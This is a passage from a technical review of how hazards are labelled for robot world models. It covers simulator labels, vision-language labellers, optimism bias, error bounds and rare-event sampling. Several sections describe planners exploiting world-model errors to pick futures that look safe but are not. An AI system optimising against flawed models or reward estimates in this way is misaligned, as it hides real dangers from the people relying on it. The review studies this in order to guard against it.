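If a simulator already records the force of a collision, there is little reason to ask a person whether one happened. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle in a pipeline that takes a successful robot demonstration, alters the next second or so of movement, runs the result and labels it from the recorded events. For example, it may lower the arm into the table or loosen the gripper so that an object slips. It labels the altered movement hazardous only if running it causes a hazardous event.

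One rule applies to unintended contact when the impulse (force multiplied by time) exceeds 0.005 newton-seconds within a simulation step of 4 milliseconds. That threshold corresponds to an average force of 1.25 newtons, roughly the weight of a small apple. Another rule applies to objects that drop more than 3 centimetres within half a second of leaving the gripper.

In one of its simulators, the pipeline produced 24,816 labelled examples in about 62 hours on eight graphics processors. A person taking 90 seconds per example would have needed about 620 hours. The pipeline also detects events that a person could not see, such as a robot arm touching itself, which the cameras often miss.

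In a blind audit, two people agreed with the labels on 95.7% of 300 random examples. Most disputes were over grazing contacts too light for the rule to count. In *SafeStage*, most disagreements went the other way, with the program reporting violations that people had not. People seem to misjudge light contact on video in both directions.

People still have to decide what counts as a hazard. Shan and colleagues used a much higher contact threshold for their test questions than for their training data, so a 5-newton touch lasting a tenth of a second is a hazard in the training data but safe in the test. Because a robot has to touch things to do its job, someone also has to specify for each task which objects it should pick up, where it may put them down and which other contacts the task requires. Adding a task takes about an hour.

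Contact thresholds also can't distinguish a knife touching a hand from a spoon touching it with the same force, though the knife is far more serious. Shan and colleagues wrote separate rules for such cases, which count it as hazardous when a knife touches a person's hand or a sharp object comes within 5 centimetres of an animal. These rules account for only 126 of the 7,392 hazardous examples. They cover only dangers that somebody thought of beforehand, whereas a person watching the video might notice others.

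The rules left 6.8% of the examples ambiguous. An AI model confirmed a label for most of these, and the researchers removed the rest. Most of the removed examples were gradual slips, so an automatic pipeline also loses some of its hard cases.

The recorded labels were good enough to train a useful safety check. A small network trained on them, which could reject planned movements, reduced the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8% in new scenes of familiar tasks, without lowering the success rate. To adapt the network to a real robot arm, the researchers ran altered movements on the arm and had a person verify the labels, so part of the training data came from real movements.

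This approach needs a simulator that tracks objects and forces. A world model that only produces video has no record of contacts, so a person or an automated system has to watch the clip.

### Automatic labellers that watch the video

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight robot policies inside a video world model and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, score each rollout from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. On about 100 rollouts that people also scored, GPT-4o's average score was about one point higher than theirs. It sometimes gave a success or near-success score to a clip in which the scene had hardly changed.

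This leniency did little harm to the project because its purpose was to rank the policies. Adding a point to every policy's score leaves the order unchanged, and the scores correlated with the results on real robots at 0.989. A safety label, however, has to be right for the individual clip. A labeller who was equally lenient about danger would label unsafe clips as safe, and the reward model would learn from those labels.

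GPT-4o was also given only one frame per second, so a collision that lasts a tenth of a second has about a one in ten chance of appearing in any frame. Sampling more frames is an easy fix, though it takes more computation. The world model had a problem that is harder to fix. Its scenes were usually stable until the robot touched something, but then the object sometimes broke apart or changed shape, so both human and automatic labellers get the worst picture at the moment of impact.

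Most of these errors appeared in the view from the robot's wrist camera. Jeon and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge progress from two fixed cameras and to use the wrist camera only to detect faults in the video. When it used all three views to judge progress, the correlation between its ranking of the policies and their real-world ranking fell from 0.970 to 0.862. The same instruction might help human labellers, though a fixed camera can miss what happens between a gripper's fingers.

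Newer models make mistakes too. Shan and colleagues gave ten of them the current camera views and planned commands for 300 robot movements and asked for the probability of a hazard. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached a balanced accuracy of 73.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe movements judged safe, so guessing would score 50%. The models had to predict the outcome instead of watching it, which is harder than labelling a finished clip.

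Their errors were systematic, however. In 21 of the questions, a robot was cutting food beside a person, and the knife would reach the person's hand in only 7 of them. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged all 21, apparently reacting to the knife and not to the position of the hand. Collecting more labels from the same model would repeat this mistake. If people check a sample of an automatic labeller's work, the sample should include clips it called safe, because checking only the clips it flagged would never reveal a hazard it had missed.

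## How do errors in the model hide hazards?

Even a perfect labeller, human or automatic, can only judge what a clip shows. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden behind something else. If the world model loses track of the obstacle, it may predict a clear path, and the planner may choose that path. A labeller watching the predicted clip would also see a clear path and mark it as safe.

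### Four ways to miss a hazard

Suppose the loading dock has a patch of wet steel next to the ledge, where a real robot would slide over the edge. Labelling can fail to protect the robot in four ways:

1. The model never generates the hazard, because no clip takes the robot onto the wet patch.
2. The model generates the situation but shows it as harmless. The robot drives onto the patch and brakes normally.
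3. The clip shows the slide, but the labeller does not recognise it.
4. The labeller marks the slide as unsafe, but the reward model does not generalise from the clip to the real dock, perhaps because the patch looks different in daylight.

A label protects the robot only if every step goes right. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model generates 90% of hazards and shows 60% of those realistically, that labellers recognise 90% of the hazards they can see, and that the reward model generalises from 90% of the resulting labels. Then

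0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.44

and the robot learns to avoid fewer than half of the hazards. Perfect labellers would raise this only to 0.49, while increasing the share of hazards shown realistically from 60% to 90% would raise it to 0.66.

### Hazards that do not exist

The model can also invent hazards. The world model of Rahtz and colleagues sometimes generated red blocks where there were none. This does little harm to their reward model, which scores one image at a time, because an image of a nearby block should get a low score whether or not the block is real. But it later harms planning, because the planner steers around blocks that aren't there.

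Invented consequences are worse. If the model wrongly shows the robot tipping over at walking pace and the labeller marks the whole clip as unsafe, the reward model may learn that driving that slowly is dangerous.

When real hazards are rare, invented ones can outnumber them. Suppose one drive in 1,000 would really end in a fall, the model shows 60% of those falls, and it also invents a fall in 1% of harmless drives. Out of 100,000 clips, about 60 will show a real fall and about 1,000 an invented one. An algorithm that searches for the lowest predicted reward will find both kinds. The resulting robot would be needlessly cautious, and its owners might then loosen its safety limit, which would weaken its protection against real hazards.

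### How small errors add up

A model can be very accurate at each step and still be useless for estimating a rare danger. Let ε be the model's largest error in predicting a single step, measured by *total variation distance*. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. If the robot has a 5% chance of sliding on its next step and the model predicts 2%, the distance is at least 0.03.

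Now run the same policy in the model and in the real world from the same starting state. As long as both runs are in the same state, we can pair up their random outcomes so that the next states also match with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance that the runs separate at any given step is therefore at most ε, and the chance that they separate at some point within H steps is at most H × ε. If they never separate, either both enter an unsafe state or neither does. It follows that

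|P_model(unsafe within H steps) − P_real(unsafe within H steps)| ≤ Hε

*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) proves the closely related result that, after t steps, the two state distributions differ by at most t times the error per step.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 50, the bound is 0.05. If the model predicts that one drive in 10,000 will end in a fall, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 20. A bound of one in 10,000 would require ε = 0.000002.

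Even that would not guarantee that the hazard appears in the model. Suppose a real robot has a two-in-a-million chance of slipping at each step, or about one in 10,000 over 50 steps. A model that is perfect except that its robots never slip has an ε of exactly 0.000002. It would pass almost any test of average accuracy, but nobody could use it to label a slip.

The bound describes the worst case, so the real error may be much smaller. Total variation can also be too strict. If positions are exact, a model that always puts the robot one millimetre too far left has a total variation error of 1, the maximum, although the mistake may not matter. The analysis in *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning from recorded data, allows several measures of model error, including total variation.

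A more serious problem is that ε has to hold in every state the robot might visit. Developers usually measure accuracy on recordings similar to the training data, so they learn little about the model's accuracy in states the recordings don't cover.

Models tend to fail in those places, according to *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026). Hansen and Wang trained a world model on video from 200 simulated tasks. Its hallucinations, meaning predictions that look plausible but differ from what would really happen, were concentrated in situations that were rare in the training data. For example, a model may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of a different maze. On the dock, the equivalent would be an open hatch redrawn as solid floor. In other cases the prediction doesn't reflect the agent's action,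 or it includes an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

Hansen and Wang also found three signals that predict how far a rollout will drift from the real outcome. Each has a correlation of about 0.8 with the actual error. One signal is how much the results vary when a prediction is repeated with different random noise. None of the three requires human labels, so a labelling tool could use them to warn people about unreliable clips.

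The signals are less suited to subtle hazards. Hansen and Wang measured error by comparing pixels, and very few pixels change when a robot brakes slightly too well on wet steel. If the robot stops in time in every repetition, there is also no variation to detect.

The same signals can guide data collection. The program imagines several trajectories, picks the one with the highest predicted hallucination and executes it in the real environment. With 50 such trajectories per task, the average score on ten unfamiliar tasks rose from 0.276 to 0.325, compared with 0.362 when the data came from experts. This worked well in simulators, where accidents do no harm, but on a real dock the trajectory with the most uncertain outcome might well be the one that goes over the ledge.

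### Why a planner finds the mistakes

A planner compares many imagined futures and picks the one with the highest score. A future can score highly because the plan is good or because an error in the model inflates the score, so the search tends to select futures that contain such errors.

The agent of Rahtz and colleagues chose the best of 128 imagined action sequences. Suppose a dock robot does the same, and 30 of its sequences take the short cut along the ledge. All 30 would really end in a fall, and the model shows each fall with a probability of 95%. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 looks safe is

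1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

The short cut is faster than any safe route, so the planner will pick a short-cut sequence that looks safe. An error rate of 5% per sequence therefore becomes a 79% chance of choosing a fall. More computing power raises that chance because the planner can examine more sequences.

Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) analyses it as a model error that reverses the ranking of policies. An error that makes every route look one second faster does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. But if the model fails to predict falls only on the ledge route, it can rank the most dangerous route first.

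*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube. When the gripper missed the cube, the world model still predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. A better search could not fix this, because the error was in the model. The researchers ran the planner in the original simulator, collected its failures and retrained both the model and the planner. On the harder version of the task, this raised the success rate from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

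Exploitation also affects the clips that people label. ReQueST searches for behaviour with high predicted reward so that a labeller can correct the reward model's mistakes. The same search will also find mistakes in the world model. A labeller might notice a cube attaching to an arm without contact. But if the clip shows the robot taking the short cut and staying on the dock, the labeller will probably mark it as good, and the label will reinforce the error.

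*SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, lists several ways to limit exploitation: training several models and checking whether they agree, keeping imagined rollouts short, and reducing the predicted reward where the model is uncertain. It points out that these methods give up any improvement outside the model's data.

They also have a weakness specific to safety. *MOPO* maximises a lower bound on how well a policy will do in the real world. Its analysis assumes an "oracle" that supplies an upper limit on the model's error. No such oracle exists for a hazard that nobody has recorded, and models trained on the same successful runs may all agree on the wrong answer. Even when the uncertainty estimate works, it only makes the robot avoid unfamiliar places, and a labeller cannot use it to tell whether those places are dangerous.

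Planners do not always exploit model errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, based on three trained versions with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests this is likely because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

Replanning helps less in some other tasks. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that saw only the first real observation and imagined five steps at a time succeeded in 23% of episodes. When it could observe the real outcome after every step, it succeeded in only 30%, because a five-step forecast was still a poor guide to a distant goal. Replanning also does little for a hazard that is hard to reverse, because by the time the robot observes that it is sliding on the wet steel, it may be too late to stop.

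### Models that expect success

Most direct measurements of these errors concern robots that fail at a task, such as dropping a cup, and researchers use these failures as a stand-in for unsafe events. Task failures and unsafe events overlap only partly, since a missed grasp is usually harmless and a robot can finish pouring tea and still burn someone. But recordings of injuries are probably even rarer than recordings of failed grasps, so there is little reason to expect models to predict injuries better.

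*MiraBench* measures optimism bias by altering the actions of a successful run so that it ought to fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early. The starting image stays the same. The bias is the share of these cases in which the model still predicts success:

optimism bias = P(model shows success | the actions really lead to failure)

*Failure preservation* is 1 minus this share.

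The paper's explanation is that the prediction combines two influences:

P(video | first image, actions) ∝ P_prior(video | first image) × P_residual(video | first image, actions)

The prior reflects what usually follows from such an image, and the residual reflects what the actions add. Suppose 95% of the recordings that start with a gripper near a cup end in success, or odds of 19 to 1. If a weak grip makes failure four times as likely relative to success, the combined odds still favour success by 19 to 4, so the model predicts success with about 83% probability even though the grip is too weak.

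Xu and colleagues prove that if each situation in the recordings comes with only one action, then for every model that uses the action, there is another that ignores it and fits the recordings equally well. This is because the situation already determines the action. Careful operators produce this kind of data when they always brake at the same distance from the ledge. A perfect fit to such recordings is therefore no evidence that the model can predict what happens if the robot brakes late. A trained network won't necessarily ignore actions, though, since it may learn something from similar situations.

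*MiraBench* tested 12 model configurations, using automatic judges that agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time. Failure preservation ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%, and nine configurations scored below 50%. The six configurations that received motor commands averaged about 22%, compared with about 52% for the six that received written instructions. A model can generate a dropped cup more easily from a sentence that describes the failure than from a small change in grip force. A robot's planner works with motor commands, so the 22% average is more relevant.

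Further training on a robot's successful demonstrations made the smaller version of DreamDojo, a robot world model, more likely to predict success, even for runs that failed. Before this training, it completed 14% of ordinary tasks in its predicted videos and preserved 48.7% of failures. Afterwards, it completed 92% of ordinary tasks but preserved only 23.1% of failures. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because a model that seldom shows success will get many failures right by default. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, since the larger version preserved just 12.8% of failures both before and after the further training.

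### Adding real failures

Xu and colleagues tried to repair released models with a method called CureWM. It keeps the first part of a successful demonstration and alters the remaining actions by varying amounts. A simulator or a real robot executes the altered version to test whether it fails. The world model then trains on both the failures and the altered runs that still succeeded. Because these runs share a starting point but end differently, the model has to use the actions to predict the outcome.

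The main test used Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and scores each action sequence for success. The released version scored 79% of 484 verified failures as likely successes. Extra training on the original data left this at about 80%, while CureWM reduced it to an average of 38% across four training runs, which ranged from 30% to 43%.

However, the model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful runs, up from 31% with the original data. To check whether it was simply predicting failure more often, Xu and colleagues measured how often it gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It rose from 0.50 to 0.74, so the model did get better at distinguishing successes from failures.

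The gains varied greatly between kinds of failure:

| Altered action | AUROC, original data | AUROC, CureWM | False alarms, original data | False alarms, CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshooting the object | 0.88 | 0.87 | 15% | 19% |
| Slipping while carrying | 0.68 | 0.70 | 28% | 30% |
| Shaking on contact | 0.52 | 0.51 | 35% | 38% |
| Gripping too weakly | 0.45 | 0.86 | 44% | 44% |
| Letting go too early | 0.57 | 0.78 | 42% | 43% |
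| Tilting the wrist | 0.41 | 0.72 | 35% | 68% |

The model still predicted shaking on contact no better than chance, even though its training data included 32 failures of that kind. For tilted wrists, its ranking improved, but it also raised false alarms on two-thirds of successful runs.

The repair carried over only partly to tasks without altered runs in the training data. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.63 in one group of these tasks and from 0.47 to 0.59 in another, but stayed near 0.5 in a third. In the third group, the model scored only 2.5% of failures as likely successes, but it also predicted failure for 99% of the successes. A low optimism score is therefore uninformative unless the false-alarm rate is also reported.

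CureWM improved the scores more than the images, which may be the most important result for labelling. On 231 of the failures, it reduced the share with a success-like score from 73% to 28%, but the share with success-like images fell only from 56% to 45%. For tilted wrists, 82% of failures still looked like successes. Labellers watch the images, so they can continue to see the wrong outcome even when the scores have improved.

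The images improved more in a test with a real robot arm and a different world model. The researchers altered demonstrations of moving a cup, executed them on the arm, and trained the model on 90 failures and some successes. Three people judged predictions for 15 new failing sequences without knowing which model had produced them. By majority vote, 8 of the 15 looked successful before this training and none did afterwards. The test was small and covered only one task, but it shows that training on real failures can correct what a labeller sees.

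The kind of failure data also mattered. With 140 failures of each type, altered demonstrations produced a much larger gap between the scores of successes and failures (0.124) than the robot's own mistakes did (0.014). The shared starting points may explain this, but the two sets of failures also differed in what went wrong and when.

Dropping a cup does little harm, but to collect the same kind of data about the ledge, someone would have to send robots over it or build a harmless imitation.

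In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also add failed runs to the training data because a model trained only on demonstrations may become too optimistic once a robot strays from them. They argue that the usual training objective contributes to the problem by weighting every part of the image equally. The small area where the gripper touches the object often decides the outcome but adds very little to the total error.

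They therefore train a second network, called a critic, to distinguish the model's rollouts from recordings with the same starting image and actions. The critic compares features that reflect how the scene changes, rather than individual pixels, over a long stretch of the rollout at once. They then train the world model to reduce the difference that the critic measures. With this step, AUROC rose from 0.712 to 0.849, and the average error in an object's position fell from 9.0 to 5.5 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide. Policies trained inside the improved model also had a success rate 12 percentage points higher on a real robot.

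An AUROC of 0.849 still means the model ranks a failed sequence above a successful one about 15% of the time. A planner that compares many sequences would have many such mistakes to exploit.

### Hazards with sharp boundaries

Danger often begins abruptly. For example, tilting a bottle slightly further can make it fall over. World models seem to smooth out such changes, so a labeller may see safe behaviour well past the point where the real behaviour would become unsafe.

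In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same robot policies in seven world models and in a reference simulator, RoboTwin. They looked for pairs of similar scenes, differing for instance in the slight movement of an object, between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. They fixed a set of 60 such pairs and measured the reference success rates again with new random seeds. In 400 of the 420 model-pair comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated the difference in success rate.

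In one case, a policy had to pick up and straighten a bottle. Turning the bottle from −60 to −80 degrees reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted that success would increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

The 95.2% partly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs. When the true change is large, a model has much more room to understate it than to overstate it, so even a model with random errors would usually understate it. Random variation in the simulator is not a good explanation for the world models' errors, because repeating the reference runs gave changes that differed by only 0.5 to 2 percentage points on average, while the models' average errors were between 46 and 72 points. For changes in an object's orientation, even the best model identified which scene was harder only 59% of the time.

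The models also predict failures at the wrong stage of a task. When a robot had to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing it in 16%. DreamDojo predicted 6% for grasping and 46% for placing. People labelling those clips would produce many examples of bad placing and very few of bad grasping, so the reward model would learn to detect failures mainly during placing, even though this policy failed more often during grasping.

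### Can a model show a disaster it has never seen?

Findings seem to conflict on whether training data must include accidents. Rahtz and colleagues removed all unsafe recordings, and their agent stayed about as safe. However, Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately included unsafe driving, and Xu and colleagues needed executed failures to repair their models.

These experiments measured different things. Rahtz and colleagues measured whether the agent fell, which it could avoid just by keeping away from the edge. For that, the model only had to predict where the next few steps would take the agent, and the edge does not affect movement until the agent crosses it.

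Xu and colleagues measured whether the model predicted the right outcome. Whether a grip holds depends on force and contact, and recordings of successful runs show only grips that held. More examples of success did not help much. When the researchers added only the arm's successful altered runs, the model's predictions for all 15 failing sequences still resembled success by an automatic measure.

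Their most direct evidence on unseen failures comes from removing one kind of failure at a time from the training data. They then tested each model on the missing kind, using two groups of failures and two training runs:

| Failure missing from training | Group | Scored as successes by the released model | Scored as successes after training on other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting go too early | A | 89% | 42% and 56% |
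| Letting go too early | B | 52% | 23% and 23% |
| Gripping too weakly | A | 81% | 45% and 19% |
| Gripping too weakly | B | 60% | 24% and 40% |
| Tilting the wrist | A | 83% | 75% and 75% |
| Tilting the wrist | B | 58% | 70% and 70% |

A model trained on some failures can therefore predict certain others. Letting go too early and gripping too weakly both end with a falling object, which may be why training on one helps the model predict the other. Tilting the wrist is a different kind of mistake, and training on the other failures made predictions worse in one group. Each group has only 24 to 36 failures, and other altered versions of the same demonstrations stayed in the training data, so performance on entirely new scenes could be lower.

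This gives some support to Rahtz and colleagues' suggestion of dropping plastic cups to learn about porcelain ones. The substitute has to fail through the same mechanism, though, and even then the benefit is uncertain. When Xu and colleagues used failures from moving a cup to repair a model, its predictions for picking up a cube did not clearly improve. A plastic cup also bounces when dropped, while a porcelain one shatters, so the model might predict the drop correctly and still get the result wrong.

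In *SAFER*, an expert annotates failures that researchers staged in advance. The car's model then keeps learning from the states the planner actually reaches. Staging works for hazards that somebody has thought of and can imitate safely.

General video models are another option because their training data is much broader than a robot's own recordings. In *MiraBench*, the general video model Wan 2.1 had the highest failure preservation, at 87.2%. But it received a written description of the failure, and it completed only 58% of ordinary tasks, so some of its failures may have been accidental. A model that can show a broken cup on request gives a labeller something to judge, but this does not show that the planner's model will predict the break when the only warning is a slightly weaker grip.

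## How are rare dangerous states brought before a labeller?

A world model may be able to show the dock robot sliding over the ledge and still hardly ever do so. If a hazard appears in a share p of randomly generated clips, the chance of seeing it at least once in n clips is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a hazard appears in one clip per 1,000, a labeller who views 500 random clips has a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance requires 2,995 clips, or about 75 hours of work at 90 seconds per clip. Those clips would contain about three examples on average, and a cost model probably needs dozens. If targeted generation raises the hazard's share to one clip in ten, the labeller needs 29 clips, or about 44 minutes, for the same 95% chance.

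Low-reward queries, people who steer the imagined robot into danger, and CureWM's altered demonstrations all raise the share of dangerous states that a labeller sees, mainly by changing what the robot does. But the same action can end well one time and badly another, so choosing a dangerous action may not be enough to produce an accident.

### Rare situations and rare outcomes

Suppose one drive in 50 crosses wet steel, and the robot slips over the ledge on one crossing in 20. A random drive then ends in a fall one time in 1,000. Starting every clip on the wet steel raises the share of falls to one in 20, but no higher, because slipping is still random.

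Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* that if a dangerous situation has probability δ and a failure has probability ε within it, random sampling needs about 1/(δε) attempts to find one failure. They instead shift the probabilities of the situation and the outcome together. They give each possible scenario a score S for how dangerous it looks, multiply its probability by exp(βS), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the method favours dangerous-looking scenarios.

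If falls score 1 and everything else scores 0, a β of about 4.7 multiplies the odds of a fall by 111, which raises the share of clips showing a fall from one in 1,000 to one in ten. But if the 1% of clips in which the robot harmlessly crosses a yellow floor marking also wrongly score 1, the same β produces a set in which half of the clips show the marking and only 5% show a fall. The review *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that guided generation can optimise a stand-in for danger and produce implausible scenes.

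Khandait and colleagues can tolerate an inaccurate generative model because they run selected scenarios in a separate simulator and learn the score from the results. When a person labels the generated clip directly, there is no separate simulation to guard against the model's errors.

### Learning from a clumsier agent

Training a danger score requires examples of failure, and a well-trained agent produces very few. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used failures from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. They trained a network to predict whether the agent would fail, given the starting conditions and the agent's stage of training. To find a failure of the finished agent, they sampled many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

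One test used a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. From random starts, the median fully trained agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes, so a tester would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. The targeted search found a fall in the median agent after 33 episodes on average. In a driving simulator, the corresponding figures were 1,000 and 5.

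Another, simpler method was to replay the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often worked, but it found no failures for one humanoid, because the agent had learned to handle those starts while still failing from others.

In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, the human guard waited longer for each example as the agent improved. Saving the early failures avoids much of that wait, but this works only if the finished agent fails in similar ways. A dock robot that at first goes over the ledge because it steers badly might, once skilled, do so only when dirt on its camera hides the edge. The early failures would then be a poor guide to the later ones.

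### Steering a video towards a spill

Many video world models are diffusion models, which refine a block of random numbers, called noise, step by step into a video. If the starting images and the robot's actions stay fixed, the initial noise alone determines which future the video shows. When a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans, one block of noise may produce a neat landing and another a spill.

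Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for the noise that produces the spill. The user describes the failure in words. The world model generates a video, and a vision-language model, which takes both video and text as input, answers whether the failure occurs in it. The score is

log P(yes) − log P(no)

where the two probabilities are the ones that the vision-language model assigns to its possible answers. The program estimates how to change the noise to raise this score, changes it slightly and generates the video again. It does this 10 times for a robot arm and 20 times for a car.

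An unrestricted search would soon reach noise unlike anything the world model trained on and produce implausible video. StressDream therefore keeps the noise within the *typical set*, the region where nearly all random samples fall. The noise for the driving model has 921,600 numbers. If we treat them as the coordinates of a point, more than 99.99% of random samples have a distance from zero within 3 of √921,600 = 960. StressDream pulls the noise back towards this distance and also penalises correlations and regular patterns in it.

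StressDream requires the noise to look ordinary but allows the outcome to be rare. This avoids a weakness of ReQueST's realism term, which penalises trajectories for being uncommon. Ordinary noise is different from the most probable noise, which would be a block of zeros that random sampling never produces.

Seo and colleagues first tested StressDream on a toy car whose steering randomly reversed, so they could calculate which action sequences could end in failure. It found most of the possible failures and rarely generated impossible ones. Without the constraint on the noise, it generated many more impossible failures.

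They then took 100 action sequences that had failed on a real robot arm, across six tasks, and had people judge whether the imagined videos showed a failure. Steering raised the share of failures that appeared in the videos from 54% to 94%. The steered videos also showed failures for some sequences that had succeeded on the real arm. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these sequences were risky and had succeeded by luck, which is plausible but makes false alarms hard to count. The steered videos showed spills from an open bag of coffee beans but not from a closed bag or a bag of sticky sweets, which is reassuring.

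Seo and colleagues also used the steered videos to train a better policy. If steering could turn a demonstration into a failure, they gave it a tenth of the usual weight in training. The robot's success rate was 71%, compared with 39% when all demonstrations had equal weight.

They steered with an automatic judge and did not train a reward model on human labels, but a labeller could judge the same videos. Producing them would take a lot of computation, since one search with the driving model takes about 30 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. A person who labels a clip every 90 seconds would need 20 of these processors to stay busy. The search is also local, so it refines its starting noise and can miss failures that need very different noise. Sometimes the score rises without any meaningful change in the video, and although a labeller would notice this, the query would be wasted.

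### Teaching and estimating

A steered video can train a cost model to recognise a spill, but it doesn't show how often the robot will spill things. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes how rare events cause problems for both training and risk estimation, because they leave the training data badly unbalanced and make the estimates highly variable.

The two purposes need different clips. Uesato and colleagues show that the quickest way to find one failure is to run the agent repeatedly from the single most dangerous starting point. Those runs would be a poor basis for estimating risk, because an estimate must cover every kind of failure and account for how common each one is. They would also be too alike to train a cost model well, since it needs varied hazards and safe clips that look similar to them.

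Estimating how often a hazard occurs takes far more clips than finding one example. With random sampling, an estimate with a relative error of e needs roughly 1/(p × e²) runs, where p is the probability of the hazard in each run. For a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 runs and an error of 10%, that is 100,000 runs, or 2,500 hours of labelling. In practice, a program or a trained cost model has to label most of the runs, and its mistakes carry over into the estimate.

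Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs. It samples dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this. The technique is *importance sampling*, and O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, write the estimate as

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ [p₀(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × 1(xᵢ is dangerous)

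Here N is the number of runs and xᵢ describes the conditions in run i. The probability of those conditions is p₀ in ordinary life and q in the simulation. The last factor is 1 if the run was dangerous and 0 if not.

Suppose the dock is wet on 1% of drives, and the robot falls on 10% of wet drives and never on dry ones. The true rate is one fall per 1,000 drives. An engineer simulates 1,000 drives and makes the dock wet in half of them, so about 50 end in a fall. The unweighted rate is 5%, which is 50 times too high. Each wet drive has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the corrected estimate is

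50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001

which is right. Ordinary sampling would have produced about one fall in the same number of runs, and often none.

O'Kelly and colleagues applied this to a simulated motorway with six cars, one of them driven by the system they were testing. A run counted as dangerous if the predicted time to a collision fell below a threshold. To find a good q, they ran simulations, shifted the sampling towards the conditions behind the most dangerous 1% of runs, and repeated the process. The resulting conditions boxed in the test car and made the cars behind it about 20% faster. Dangerous events became 2 to 20 times as common, depending on the system and the threshold.

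For the rarest events, importance sampling gave a modest but useful gain in precision. With 100,000 runs, ordinary sampling estimated 20 dangerous events per million with a standard error of 14. Importance sampling gave the same estimate with a standard error of 9.

### When the sampler overlooks a hazard

A reweighted estimate can look precise and still be badly wrong. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a case with two separate dangerous regions, where the sampler accounts for only one.

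In a simple example, gusts of wind push the dock robot sideways, with strengths that follow a standard bell curve. A gust stronger than 3 to the right sends it over the ledge, and a gust stronger than 2.5 to the left sends it into an open hatch. The true chance of an accident is about 0.76%. An engineer who knows only about the ledge centres the simulated gusts on 3 to the right. About half of the runs then end in a fall, but a gust strong enough to push the robot into the hatch appears only about once in 50 million runs. The estimate settles near 0.135%, less than a fifth of the true chance, and the usual checks miss the error because the many falls make the results look stable.

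The results of O'Kelly and colleagues may contain a mild case of this. At one of the less strict thresholds, importance sampling estimated 1,080 dangerous events per million runs, while 1.3 million ordinary runs gave a rate of 1,330 per million. The gap is about two and a half standard errors. It could be chance, since they compared several thresholds, but an overlooked region would also make the estimate too low.

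Arief and colleagues use a network to draw a deliberately wide boundary around the dangerous conditions, then estimate the chance of landing anywhere inside it. This gives an upper limit on the risk instead of a best guess. Their guarantee assumes that conditions more extreme than a dangerous one are also dangerous. This is reasonable for gusts, but less so for a robot that tips over at one particular speed because of a vibration.

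The weights also depend on p₀, the frequency of each condition in ordinary life. If the dock is actually wet on 3% of drives, not the assumed 1%, the estimate in the earlier example is too low by a factor of three. O'Kelly and colleagues learned their traffic model from recordings of a real motorway, and they stress that the probability is meaningful only if such a model is accurate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that the real distribution of environments is hard to model, which can bias the resulting guarantees. Scenarios that people build by hand, for example from police crash reports, may not match real frequencies either, according to *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026).

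The search can find dangerous conditions even if p₀ is wrong, so an engineer who only wants clips for a cost model can accept much rougher frequencies than one who wants to know the accident rate.

### How oversampling affects a cost model

Oversampling hazards can still distort a cost model's predictions if they are meant to be probabilities. Suppose the generator selects clips by how they end, so that falls make up one clip in ten instead of one in 1,000. This multiplies the odds of a fall by 111. If the robot really falls 1% of the time from a certain spot, a cost model trained on these clips will predict about 53%. A limit of one fall per thousand trips would then rule out behaviour that causes far fewer falls than that.

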